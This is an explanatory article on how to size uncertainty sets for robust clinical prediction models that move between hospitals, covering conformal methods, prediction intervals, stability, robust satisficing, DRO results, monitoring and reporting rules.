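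Suppose the original ranges cover 98% of younger patients and 83% of older ones, which is 95% overall, and the smallest group to consider is 20% of patients. Older patients are then the worst group. Widening the ranges until they cover 95% of older patients might raise coverage to 99.5% for younger patients and 98.6% overall. The formula converts that overall coverage into ρ = 0.094, which allows for hospitals with up to 32% older patients. Yet the widened ranges would cover 95% of patients even at a hospital with only older patients, if patients of the same age had the same outcomes there. So this ρ, like a tuned c, doesn't measure how much hospitals differ.

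The developer also has to choose the smallest group to consider instead of choosing ρ directly, since ρ depends on that group. Cauchois and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect future data to shift less than the existing data already vary, but they call the method "still heuristic". A hospital whose patients are all much alike would produce a small ρ, even if other hospitals were very different.

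They tested the method on new versions of two standard photograph collections, which other researchers had rebuilt by following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets meant to cover 95% of the images covered 88% in one collection, and sets meant to cover 90% covered 80% in the other. The robust sets consistently covered more without being much larger. This is good evidence that even careful replication produces a shift worth guarding against, but hospitals do not try to replicate each other, so the shift between them could be a different size.

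### Prediction intervals for a new site

Medical statisticians have long used a different method for the same problem. They measure a model's performance at each of K sites and assume that the true values follow a bell curve. The usual 95% *prediction interval* for a new site is

$$\hat\mu\;\pm\;t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

where μ̂ is the average across sites, SE is its standard error, τ̂ is the estimated standard deviation between sites, and t is about 2.2 for 12 sites. A confidence interval leaves out τ̂, because it describes only the uncertainty about the average.

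Riley and colleagues illustrate the difference with another model for deep vein thrombosis, which Debray and colleagues tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The ratio of predicted to observed cases averaged 1.02, almost perfect, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. But the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so at a new site the model might predict anywhere from 38 to 272 cases for every 100 that occurred. τ̂ is therefore about 0.42 on the logarithmic scale. Even if infinitely many studies had shown that the average was exactly 1.02, the prediction interval would still run from about 0.45 to 2.3.

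Twelve studies can support a 95% interval only because the formula assumes a bell curve. If we assume only that the sites are exchangeable, a new site's result has a probability of about 11/13, or 85%, of falling between the lowest and highest of the 12. The bell curve gives an estimate of how far outside that range a site might fall, but 12 results are too few to check whether the curve's tails are accurate. A developer could apply the same formula to the logarithms of past set sizes, but it would have the same weakness.

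A prediction interval based on more sites is easier to trust, but it may still be wide. Riley and colleagues analysed QRISK2, a British model of cardiovascular risk, in 364 general practices. Its average C statistic (the AUROC, for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

These intervals describe performance directly, so they reflect every cause of variation that affected the past sites. Riley and colleagues list differences in patient mix, treatment, measurement methods and disease definition as such causes. A developer who only wants to know how a finished model will perform elsewhere may not need an uncertainty set. The developer does need one to build another model that withstands these differences.

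### Variation across 82 intensive care hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) suits this problem because it tests conformal thresholds on hospitals that were not used to set them. The study used 106,488 records from the 82 eICU hospitals with at least 500 records each to predict death in hospital from the first day's data. It divided the hospitals into separate groups: about 60% for training the model, 10% for choosing how to group patients, 10% for setting the conformal thresholds and 20% for testing. Across ten different divisions, 76 hospitals served as test sites at least once.

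A developer could use the same design to choose a set size, though ten percent of even 82 hospitals is only about eight. The size needed at the next hospital could exceed the largest of eight sizes with a probability of 1/9, or 11%. The results also may not apply to small hospitals, because only those with 500 records were included.

You et al. compared one threshold for everyone with separate thresholds for patients who did and did not have a certain measurement, such as urine output. They aimed for 90% coverage and recorded how much coverage in the worse group differed from that target. When they combined patients from all the test hospitals, separate thresholds reduced this gap by 1.9 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.2 for a neural network and 0.3 for boosted decision trees. When they calculated the gap within each hospital and then averaged, the reductions were only 0.45 points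 for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network. For the trees, the gap grew by 0.23 points, though this could be due to chance.

For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the difference arose because errors in opposite directions cancel when hospitals are combined. You et al. construct an example in which coverage is exactly 90% for both groups of patients overall, but each hospital has 80% coverage in one group and 100% in the other. For the boosted trees, the difference arose because combining patients gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. A developer who combines the past hospitals into one test population can therefore miss the variation needed to choose a size.

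Mortality varied widely between hospitals. It was between 8.1% and 10.9% in the ten combined test populations, but ranged from 0% to 43.8% among patients grouped by hospital and by whether they had the measurement. Some of these groups had fewer than 40 patients, which exaggerates the extremes. The choice of performance measure also matters. With separate thresholds, the prediction sets from the boosted trees had an overall coverage of 89.5%, but they included death as a possible outcome for only 16% of the patients who died. Overall coverage could therefore be similar across hospitals even if the model failed the sickest patients in all of them.

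### The smallest shift that makes a model unacceptable

Instead of predicting how different the next hospital will be, a developer can run the stress test in reverse, as Li, Namkoong and Xia showed. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a model's *stability* as the smallest KL divergence at which its average loss reaches an unacceptable level y:

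$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\left\{D(Q\,\|\,P)\;:\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge y\right\}$$

With a limit of y = 0.20 and changes in age mix only, the three models in the running example have very different stabilities.

| Model | Loss in training population | Share of older patients at which loss reaches 0.20 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 50% | 0.22 |
| B | 0.168 | 100% | 1.61 |
| C | 0.19 | never | infinite |

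To find this population, one weights each training patient in proportion to e^(λℓ), where ℓ is the patient's expected loss, and raises λ until the average loss reaches the limit. For model A, λ is 6.93, which gives older patients four times the weight of younger ones and brings the older patients' share to 50%. The search is again over a single number, λ, however many features there are. When the limit is high, the result depends on a few patients with very large losses, so the estimate is less precise. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this for the class of loss distributions they study.

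Namkoong and colleagues applied the measure to the US National Health Interview Survey, as if they were analysts in 2015. Their models used 396 features of low-income people to predict whether each person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They allowed shifts in a few core variables, such as education, employment, health status and home visits by health professionals, and assumed that everything else stayed the same among people with the same values of these variables. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the models' error in 2015.

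| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

An analyst choosing by error rate would have picked the boosted trees, which were the least stable model. They were also the least stable at the other limits tried, from 28% to 50%. Their performance fell substantially in the survey data up to 2018, while that of the other two models did not. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over those years.

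The measure was less useful for comparing the other two models, which differed in stability but performed about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that it may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons. Results from three models on one dataset are also weak evidence that stability predicts later performance in general.

They argue that people can state a tolerable error more easily than a plausible KL divergence. But the result is still a KL divergence, which a hospital has to interpret. One way is to convert it to a group size, since a group that makes up a share a of the training population has a divergence of log(1/a). A stability of 0.638 therefore means that the error rate stays below 44% in every group that is defined by the core variables and makes up more than 53% of the population. For logistic regression, the figure is 38%.

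Even a hospital that knew its divergence from the training population could not conclude from it that the model would fail there. A hospital with no older patients has a divergence of 0.22, equal to model A's stability, but A's loss there is only 0.10. The developer should therefore describe the population in which the model fails, for example as one where half the patients are older, so that a hospital can check the description against its admissions.

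### Fixing the acceptable loss instead of the size

The same idea can guide the choice of model. In *robust satisficing*, the developer fixes an acceptable loss and the optimisation determines the size of the uncertainty set. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes one form, which looks for the largest set over which the loss stays acceptable. If the acceptable loss is 0.17, model A is the better choice because it stays within that limit when up to 35% of patients are older, compared with 25% for model B. If the acceptable loss is 0.185, B is better because it stays within the limit up to 62.5%, compared with 42.5% for A. If the acceptable loss is 0.19 or more, model C stays within it for every age mix.

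Choosing the target therefore determines the model, just as choosing the size does. B is the best choice only for targets between 0.175 and 0.19, a range of 1.5 percentage points if the losses are error rates. The corresponding sizes run from 37.5% to 75% older patients. Many clinicians could say which half of that range their hospital falls in, but few could say whether an error rate of 17% is acceptable and one of 18% is not.

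A second form of robust satisficing has no boundary between populations inside and outside a set. For an acceptable loss τ, it chooses the model with the smallest *fragility* φ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+\varphi\,d(Q,P)\qquad\text{for every population } Q$$

where d is the Wasserstein distance. The loss may exceed τ, but only in proportion to the shift. In the age example, d can be the change in the share of older patients. With τ = 0.17, the fragility is 0.1625 for A and 0.0375 for B, while C fails to meet the target even in the training population. This version chooses B, although the largest-set version chose A for the same target. At the hospital with 60% older patients, it guarantees that B's loss will be at most 0.17 + 0.0375 × 0.4 = 0.185, and the actual loss is 0.184.

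Li, Mao and colleagues compare this second form, robust satisficing, with DRO when the developer has partial information about the shift. In their bounds, excess loss under DRO grows with the distance by which the target population lies outside the set, while under robust satisficing it grows with the target's full distance from the training population, but at a lower rate. If the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, their analysis favours DRO, because the developer can give the set exactly the right radius.

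If the developer knows the direction of the shift but greatly underestimates its size, robust satisficing can do better. In their analysis, it is guaranteed to do better when the assumed shift is at most a fraction 1 − φ/L of the true one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. For example, if φ is 60% of L, the guarantee holds when the assumed shift is at most 40% of the true one. When the developer assumes the right amount or too much, the bounds do not determine which method is better.

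A size taken from past hospitals indicates how far a new hospital may be from the training population but not how it will differ, because hospitals equally far from that population can differ in different ways. When a population is ageing, the developer knows that patients will be older but not by how much. However, Li, Mao and colleagues tested the methods on problems of ordering stock, so their relevance to hospitals is still theoretical.

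Their comparison also shows that robust satisficing still requires thinking about the size of the shift. In both cases they derive τ from an assumed shift by calculating the loss an ordinary model would have after it. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who showed that for convex problems one can match a radius with a target so that both methods give the same solution.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) offers the same choice of starting point for decisions based on a model's predictions. One method starts with a reliability level and guards against the worst case in a set calibrated to that level, while the other starts with an acceptable target and limits how far the result can miss it as the prediction error grows.

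### Who can judge the distance

Ranking past hospitals lets the developer choose a size before anyone has bought the model, and gives a probability that holds if the hospitals are exchangeable. But this probability applies to hospitals in general. Even if 12 out of 13 hospitals lie inside the set, a hospital that specialises in the care of older patients may lie outside it, and the developer may never learn this.

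Reporting the point at which a model fails postpones the judgement until the hospital is known, when someone there can look up the relevant figures. This works for age, diagnoses and test ordering, but less well for conditional shift, because a hospital that has never used the model may not know whether its patients fare worse than patients with the same records elsewhere. Postponing the judgement also leaves it to people at the hospital, who may have no statistician and may already want to install the model.

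The two kinds of information are more useful together. The developer of model A could report that its loss reaches 0.20 when half the patients are older, and that the highest share of older patients at 12 other hospitals was 45%. With so few hospitals, as many as 22% of all hospitals might still exceed 50% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). A hospital where 60% of patients are older wouldn't need that estimate, because it could see from its own admission figures that model A is unsuitable.

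## Checking the size before and after the model is used

After choosing a set size, but before the model is installed, a developer can check how much the size matters by repeating the model selection at a range of sizes. For each selected model, the developer records performance on average, in its worst group and in the worst case. The table shows these results for models A, B and C when only the age mix may change and older patients make up 20% of the training population.

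| α | Highest share of older patients | Model chosen | Worst-case loss | Loss at the training mix | Loss for older patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | A | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 33% | A | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 40% | B | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 67% | B | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 80% | C | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 100% | C | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.19 |

The worst-case loss rises continuously, so a plot of it alone would not show the two sizes at which the choice of model changes, α = 0.53 and α = 0.27. Moving from A to B raises the loss at the training mix by 0.028 and lowers the loss for older patients by 0.10. Moving from B to C raises the first by another 0.022 and lowers the second by only 0.01.

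A developer doesn't need to decide between α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, because both lead to B. The choice between 0.25 and 0.3 does matter, but wrongly choosing B adds less loss than wrongly choosing C. B's loss is only 0.002 above C's at a hospital with 80% older patients, while C's loss is 0.022 above B's at a hospital that resembles the training population. With real data, the fitted models also vary by chance, so the developer should refit several times at each size before treating a bend in the curve as real.

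### What robust training has gained and lost on clinical data

Robust training has often reduced performance on clinical data without a clear benefit. Pfohl and colleagues compared standard training on all patients with five versions of group DRO and with simpler alternatives, such as training a separate model for each group or giving every group equal weight. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and tested the methods on five tasks. Three tasks used Stanford's hospital records to predict, on admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days or return within 30 days. The other two predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 patients from the MIMIC-III database and 30,680 from eICU.

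The alternatives rarely beat standard training, either overall or for any group. For predicting deaths at Stanford, DRO's only gain was slightly better calibration (agreement between predicted and actual risks) for patients aged 75 to 90. When the groups were age bands, DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. It did not improve predictions of readmission, and standard training also did best on both intensive care tasks.

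These results matter for new hospitals even though the test patients came from the same databases as the training patients. If a robust model does not have a lower loss in any of the groups, it cannot have a lower loss at a hospital that differs from those databases only in how common the groups are.

A likely reason is that the models were flexible and had plenty of data. Reweighting does little to improve a flexible prediction model, as with a flexible treatment rule. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that there might have been benefits with simpler models, smaller cohorts or a more extreme imbalance between groups. When a model performs poorly for a group, they recommend collecting more data or more informative features.

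They also found that the choice of loss affects which group counts as the worst. The model had an AUROC of 0.73 for both patients aged 18 to 30 and those aged 75 to 90, but 0.7% of the younger group died, compared with 4.1% of the older one. Average loss was mostly higher in groups with higher death rates. A method that protects the group with the highest loss may therefore concentrate on the group with the highest death rate, even if the model ranks patients in another group just as badly.

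*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* tests conditions that favour robustness more. In one simulation, a smaller group grows from 5% of training patients to 20% of test patients. One feature raises the risk of death in the larger group and lowers it in the smaller one, so a simple model that doesn't know which group each patient belongs to cannot fit both groups well. The features have the same distribution in both groups, so a demographic table would not reveal the shift. Because the smaller group becomes four times as common, α = 0.25 is enough for the uncertainty set to include the test population.

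The researchers tried values of α from 1 down to 0.05, and smaller values improved *concordance* in the worse-served group. Concordance is the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by survival, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Overall concordance fell slightly at α = 0.05.

A harder simulation had ten features and 500 training patients, and the smaller group grew from 10% to 20%. The ordinary model ranked patients in the smaller group worse than chance, with a concordance of 0.458. The study's own robust method raised concordance in the worse-served group to 0.526, barely better than chance, but lowered overall concordance from 0.787 to 0.708, which is a poor trade-off.

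The study also used two clinical datasets, one of 1,793 breast cancer patients and one of 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. It divided each dataset into four groups, the cancer patients by age and whether the tumour had oestrogen receptors, and the residents by age and sex. The table compares standard and robust training. The last column gives the integrated Brier score, the squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, averaged over time.

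| Data and model | Worst-group concordance, standard → robust | Overall concordance, standard → robust | Squared error, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, linear | 0.575 → 0.607 | 0.664 → 0.683 | 0.167 → 0.186 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.584 → 0.575 | 0.670 → 0.655 | 0.167 → 0.179 |
| Minnesota, linear | 0.629 → 0.631 | 0.797 → 0.798 | 0.093 → 0.120 |
| Minnesota, neural network | 0.608 → 0.605 | 0.797 → 0.780 | 0.092 → 0.114 |

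Worst-group concordance rose noticeably in only one of the four comparisons, and that gain of 0.032 is no larger than the typical variation between runs. Squared error rose in all four, by between 7% and 29%, but the average loss among the worst 5% of test patients fell by about a tenth. A hospital that only ranks patients for follow-up might accept this trade-off. A doctor who tells patients their chance of surviving five years should be more reluctant, because those probabilities became less accurate.

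The same study shows that a more cautious size can increase error without helping the worst group. In a version of the Minnesota data with some deliberately corrupted records, the researchers tuned an older robust method for linear models twice, first using its average loss on the worst 10% of validation patients and then on the worst 5%. Worst-group concordance was 0.626 both times, while the squared error rose from 0.107 to 0.125.

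### Wrong records that look like a vulnerable group

Robust training gives more weight to patients with high losses, and a wrong record usually has a high loss. Suppose 2% of training patients have badly wrong survival times, and these patients have the largest losses. They make up 4% of the half of patients with the highest losses, 20% of the top tenth and 40% of the top twentieth. As α falls and the uncertainty set grows, the model learns more from errors.

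The survival study deals with this by first setting aside the fraction ε of patients with the highest losses and then looking for the worst fraction α among the rest. In the ten-feature simulation, its authors replaced 2% of the training patients with outliers whose risks ran in the opposite direction to the larger group's. With α fixed at 0.1, the results were:

| Method | Overall, 500 training patients | Worst group, 500 | Overall, 1,000 training patients | Worst group, 1,000 |
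|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.787 | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.449 |
| Robust, ε = 0 | 0.599 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.441 |
| Robust, ε = 0.01 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| Robust, ε = 0.02 | 0.737 | 0.522 | 0.746 | 0.455 |
| Robust, ε = 0.05 | 0.764 | 0.458 | 0.774 | 0.460 |

Without trimming, the robust method lost nearly 20 points of overall concordance and barely helped the worst group. Setting ε = 0.05 eliminated most of the overall loss but also the benefit to the worst group, presumably because the method also discarded members of the group it was meant to protect. The best ε was 0.02 with 500 patients and 0.01 with 1,000, though chance could explain that difference.

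So ε is a second size that someone has to justify, and it can't be chosen from the losses alone, because a rare kind of patient and a typing error can look identical. The study suggests using data-quality checks to narrow the range for ε. A developer can also ask a clinician to read the records that receive the most weight. If many of them are mistakes, α is too small for data of that quality. Averaging the loss over patients with the same features, as Duchi and colleagues do, reduces the influence of isolated errors but not of errors that affect a whole category of patients.

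### Testing the assumption on a hospital's admissions

Once a hospital uses the model, its admissions data can show that part of the assumption is wrong. Assuming α = 0.25 means that no group is more than four times as common at the hospital as in training, so a group that makes up 10% of training patients can make up at most 40% of the hospital's.

Suppose the hospital checks a random sample of 200 patients each month. If the true share were exactly 40%, the sample would contain 80 members of the group on average, with a standard deviation of

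$$\sqrt{200\times0.4\times0.6}\approx 6.9$$

If the true share were exactly at the 40% limit, a count of 92 or more out of 200 would occur only about 5% of the time. A count of 92, or 46%, is therefore reasonable evidence that the true share exceeds the limit. A count of 85 is also above 40%, but it could easily occur by chance.

The test often misses a small breach. If the true share is 45%, the count reaches 92 in only about 42% of months, compared with 88% if the true share is 50%. Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A hospital exactly at the limit has about a 45% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to 99 patients reduces that chance to about 5%, but then even a true share of 50% sets off an alarm in only 58% of months. Combining a year's samples gives 2,400 patients and narrows the margin to 1.6 percentage points, but by then the hospital has relied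 on the model for a year. It makes sense to run the monthly check to catch sudden changes and the yearly check to catch slow ones.

The limit of 40% is uncertain. If the training data contain 1,000 patients, 100 of them in the group, the group's true share of the training population could plausibly be from 8.1% to 11.9%, which puts the limit between 33% and 47%. A group that makes up more than a quarter of training patients can't exceed its limit when α = 0.25, because four times its share is more than 100%. Small groups, such as dialysis patients or transplant recipients, are therefore the useful ones to monitor, as long as the training data contain enough of them. A developer who used the robustness constant needs a different limit, which for the same 10% group is 62% when c = 2 and k = 2.

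A breach removes the worst-case guarantee, but the model may still work, since it may perform well for the growing group. The hospital should check the model's performance in that group before deciding whether to withdraw it.

Passing the test leaves most of the assumption unchecked, because admission counts reveal neither a rise in unrecorded frailty nor a conditional shift.

The hospital can use outcomes for a second check, which can detect both problems. At α = 0.25 the developer in the running example would have chosen model C, which has an error rate of 19% in both age groups and therefore at any age mix. If C makes 50 errors in 200 patients, a different age mix cannot be the reason, and chance would produce at least that many errors only about 2% of the time, so something outside the assumption has probably changed. This check takes longer because the hospital must wait for outcomes,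 and it can mislead where doctors choose only some patients for the test that reveals the outcome.

### Finding out why a validation disappoints

To find out whether unfamiliar patients explain a poor result at a new hospital, Azizmalayeri and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. The developer trains it on the original patients, so a larger reconstruction error indicates that a new patient is less like them. The developer can send the trained autoencoder to other hospitals without sending patient records.

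Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied this to the five largest of the 16 hospitals in the Dutch heart registry. They treated each in turn as the new hospital and trained a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days of valve implantation. At hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5, the model's predictions were less accurate than for held-out patients from the training hospitals. They then reweighted each new hospital's patients to resemble those at the training hospitals. The gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so unfamiliar patients were probably the main cause there, but it remained larger at hospital 5.

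Someone auditing the set size would need to respond differently to these results depending on the hospital. A larger set of covariate shifts might have covered hospital 1, 3 or 4, to the extent that their unfamiliar patients had some counterparts in the training data. No set of covariate shifts, however large, would help at hospital 5 if similar patients fare differently there than elsewhere. Surgeons at hospital 5 reached the heart through an artery in the leg in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals, which is one sign that practice there is different.

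At all five hospitals, the model's squared error was higher for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones. This difference overstates the problem if unfamiliar patients are also sicker, because squared error depends on how common death is. Suppose 3% of familiar patients and 8% of unfamiliar ones die, and a model gives everyone the correct average risk for their group. Its squared error is 0.029 for familiar patients and 0.074 for unfamiliar ones, even though it is equally well calibrated for both. An auditor should therefore also compare predicted with actual deaths in each group. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that no clear boundary separates familiar from unfamiliar patients, so the auditor should try several cut-offs.

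### Writing the justification down

Most of these checks need a written claim to check against. The table shows what a developer might write for model B, using the shares of older patients at the 12 other hospitals discussed earlier.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of set | The age mix may change. Error rates within each age group stay the same. |
| Size | α = 0.44 |
| Claim in plain language | Older patients will make up no more than 45% of patients at the new hospital. |
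| Evidence for the size | Their share was between 12% and 45% at 12 hospitals that supplied no training data. |
| Evidence for the type of set | Model B's error rates by age at those 12 hospitals |
| Assumptions | The new hospital is exchangeable with the 12. Older patients there are no frailer than those in training. |
| Cost | B's error rate is 16.8% at the training mix, compared with 14% for model A. |
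| Sensitivity | B remains the best choice for any α between 0.27 and 0.53. |
| Reasons to revise | The share of older patients is clearly above 45%, the error rate is clearly above 17.8%, or the hospital changes its treatment protocols or testing policy. |

The 17.8% is B's worst-case error rate when 45% of patients are older. "Clearly" also needs a numerical definition, such as a monthly count that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

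The document should show how much evidence supports each part, since this may vary. Here, the size is based on evidence from twelve hospitals, while no evidence supports the claim about frailty, so a reader at the new hospital can see at once which entry to question. The developer should also date the document before seeing any results from that hospital. Otherwise, the developer could easily reduce α after a breach and present the new value as the original assumption.

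### What disclosure rules and reporting standards require

In the United States, hospitals are about to lose a source of some of this information. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the tool's intended population, training data, validation, performance and monitoring among them. A hospital that learned the age mix of the training data from these disclosures could calculate the smallest uncertainty set that would include its own patients.

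On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that ends this requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) calls the disclosures "AI model cards". When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, but still dropped the model cards, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and a few provisions take effect on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

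The objection about clinical utility has some force for a doctor with a patient waiting. It is weaker for whoever decides whether to install the model, because that person needs to know which patients the training data describe. A hospital can still ask for this information in its purchase contract, though a small hospital has less power to insist on it than a large chain.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the data. For high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, it requires datasets to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used and to take account of the particular setting. The EU has postponed these requirements. They would make developers consider the target hospitals, but "sufficiently representative" doesn't specify how different a hospital may be. Stating α would be one way to specify this.

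Researchers who publish a validation study can follow the TRIPOD reporting guideline, updated in 2024 for machine learning as TRIPOD+AI. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend it and add advice that supports parts of the written justification. The validation data should represent the population and setting where the model will be used. Researchers should report how closely these data resemble the development data and examine performance in key subgroups. For example, UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a validation there leaves the model's performance in older and younger patients uncertain. This advice applies to validation studies, and a hospital can buy a model that has none.

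### Validating again at each hospital

Even a good validation study may not apply to the next hospital. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tested models built at one hospital on patients from others. The patients came from six academic hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan, and had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Calibration was worse when the two hospitals differed more in features and outcomes together, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A model may therefore pass its validation because the hospital that tested it happens to resemble the one that built it.

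The pairs of hospitals all come from the same six, so these correlations are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Part of the relationship also follows almost directly from arithmetic. If cancer returns in 60% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another, a model that correctly predicts the average at the first will be wrong at the second unless its features explain the difference. The relationship still supports validating a model repeatedly at each hospital that uses it, because a hospital can change over time as easily as it can differ from another hospital.

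Local validation needs outcomes, and many hospitals have too few. The largest hospital in the Dutch study had 2,672 valve patients over 11 years, of whom 2.8% died within 30 days, or about seven a year. If the model predicts seven deaths and seven occur, the usual 95% confidence interval for the hospital's true rate still runs from 40% to 206% of the prediction. The 11 smaller hospitals in the registry averaged fewer than half as many patients, so a yearly check there would detect only very large errors in the model's predictions.

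Checking the total number of deaths is also the least demanding kind of validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients, and observed deaths were within 1% of the number expected. Yet the model overestimated risk for patients with a predicted risk above 20%. To find such an error in the patients who matter most, a hospital needs data on many more deaths than it needs to check the total.

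Riley, Archer and colleagues point out that collecting new data for a validation is slow and expensive, while existing records are cheaper but may lack important predictors or measure outcomes differently. A large teaching hospital can assign a statistician to the problem. A small hospital might share the work with others that treat similar patients in similar ways, though pooled results can hide a failure at one hospital. The small hospital can still do the monthly count of admissions by age and diagnosis, which requires no outcome data and little expertise. It may have to rely for years on evidence from other hospitals for the conditional part of the assumption.
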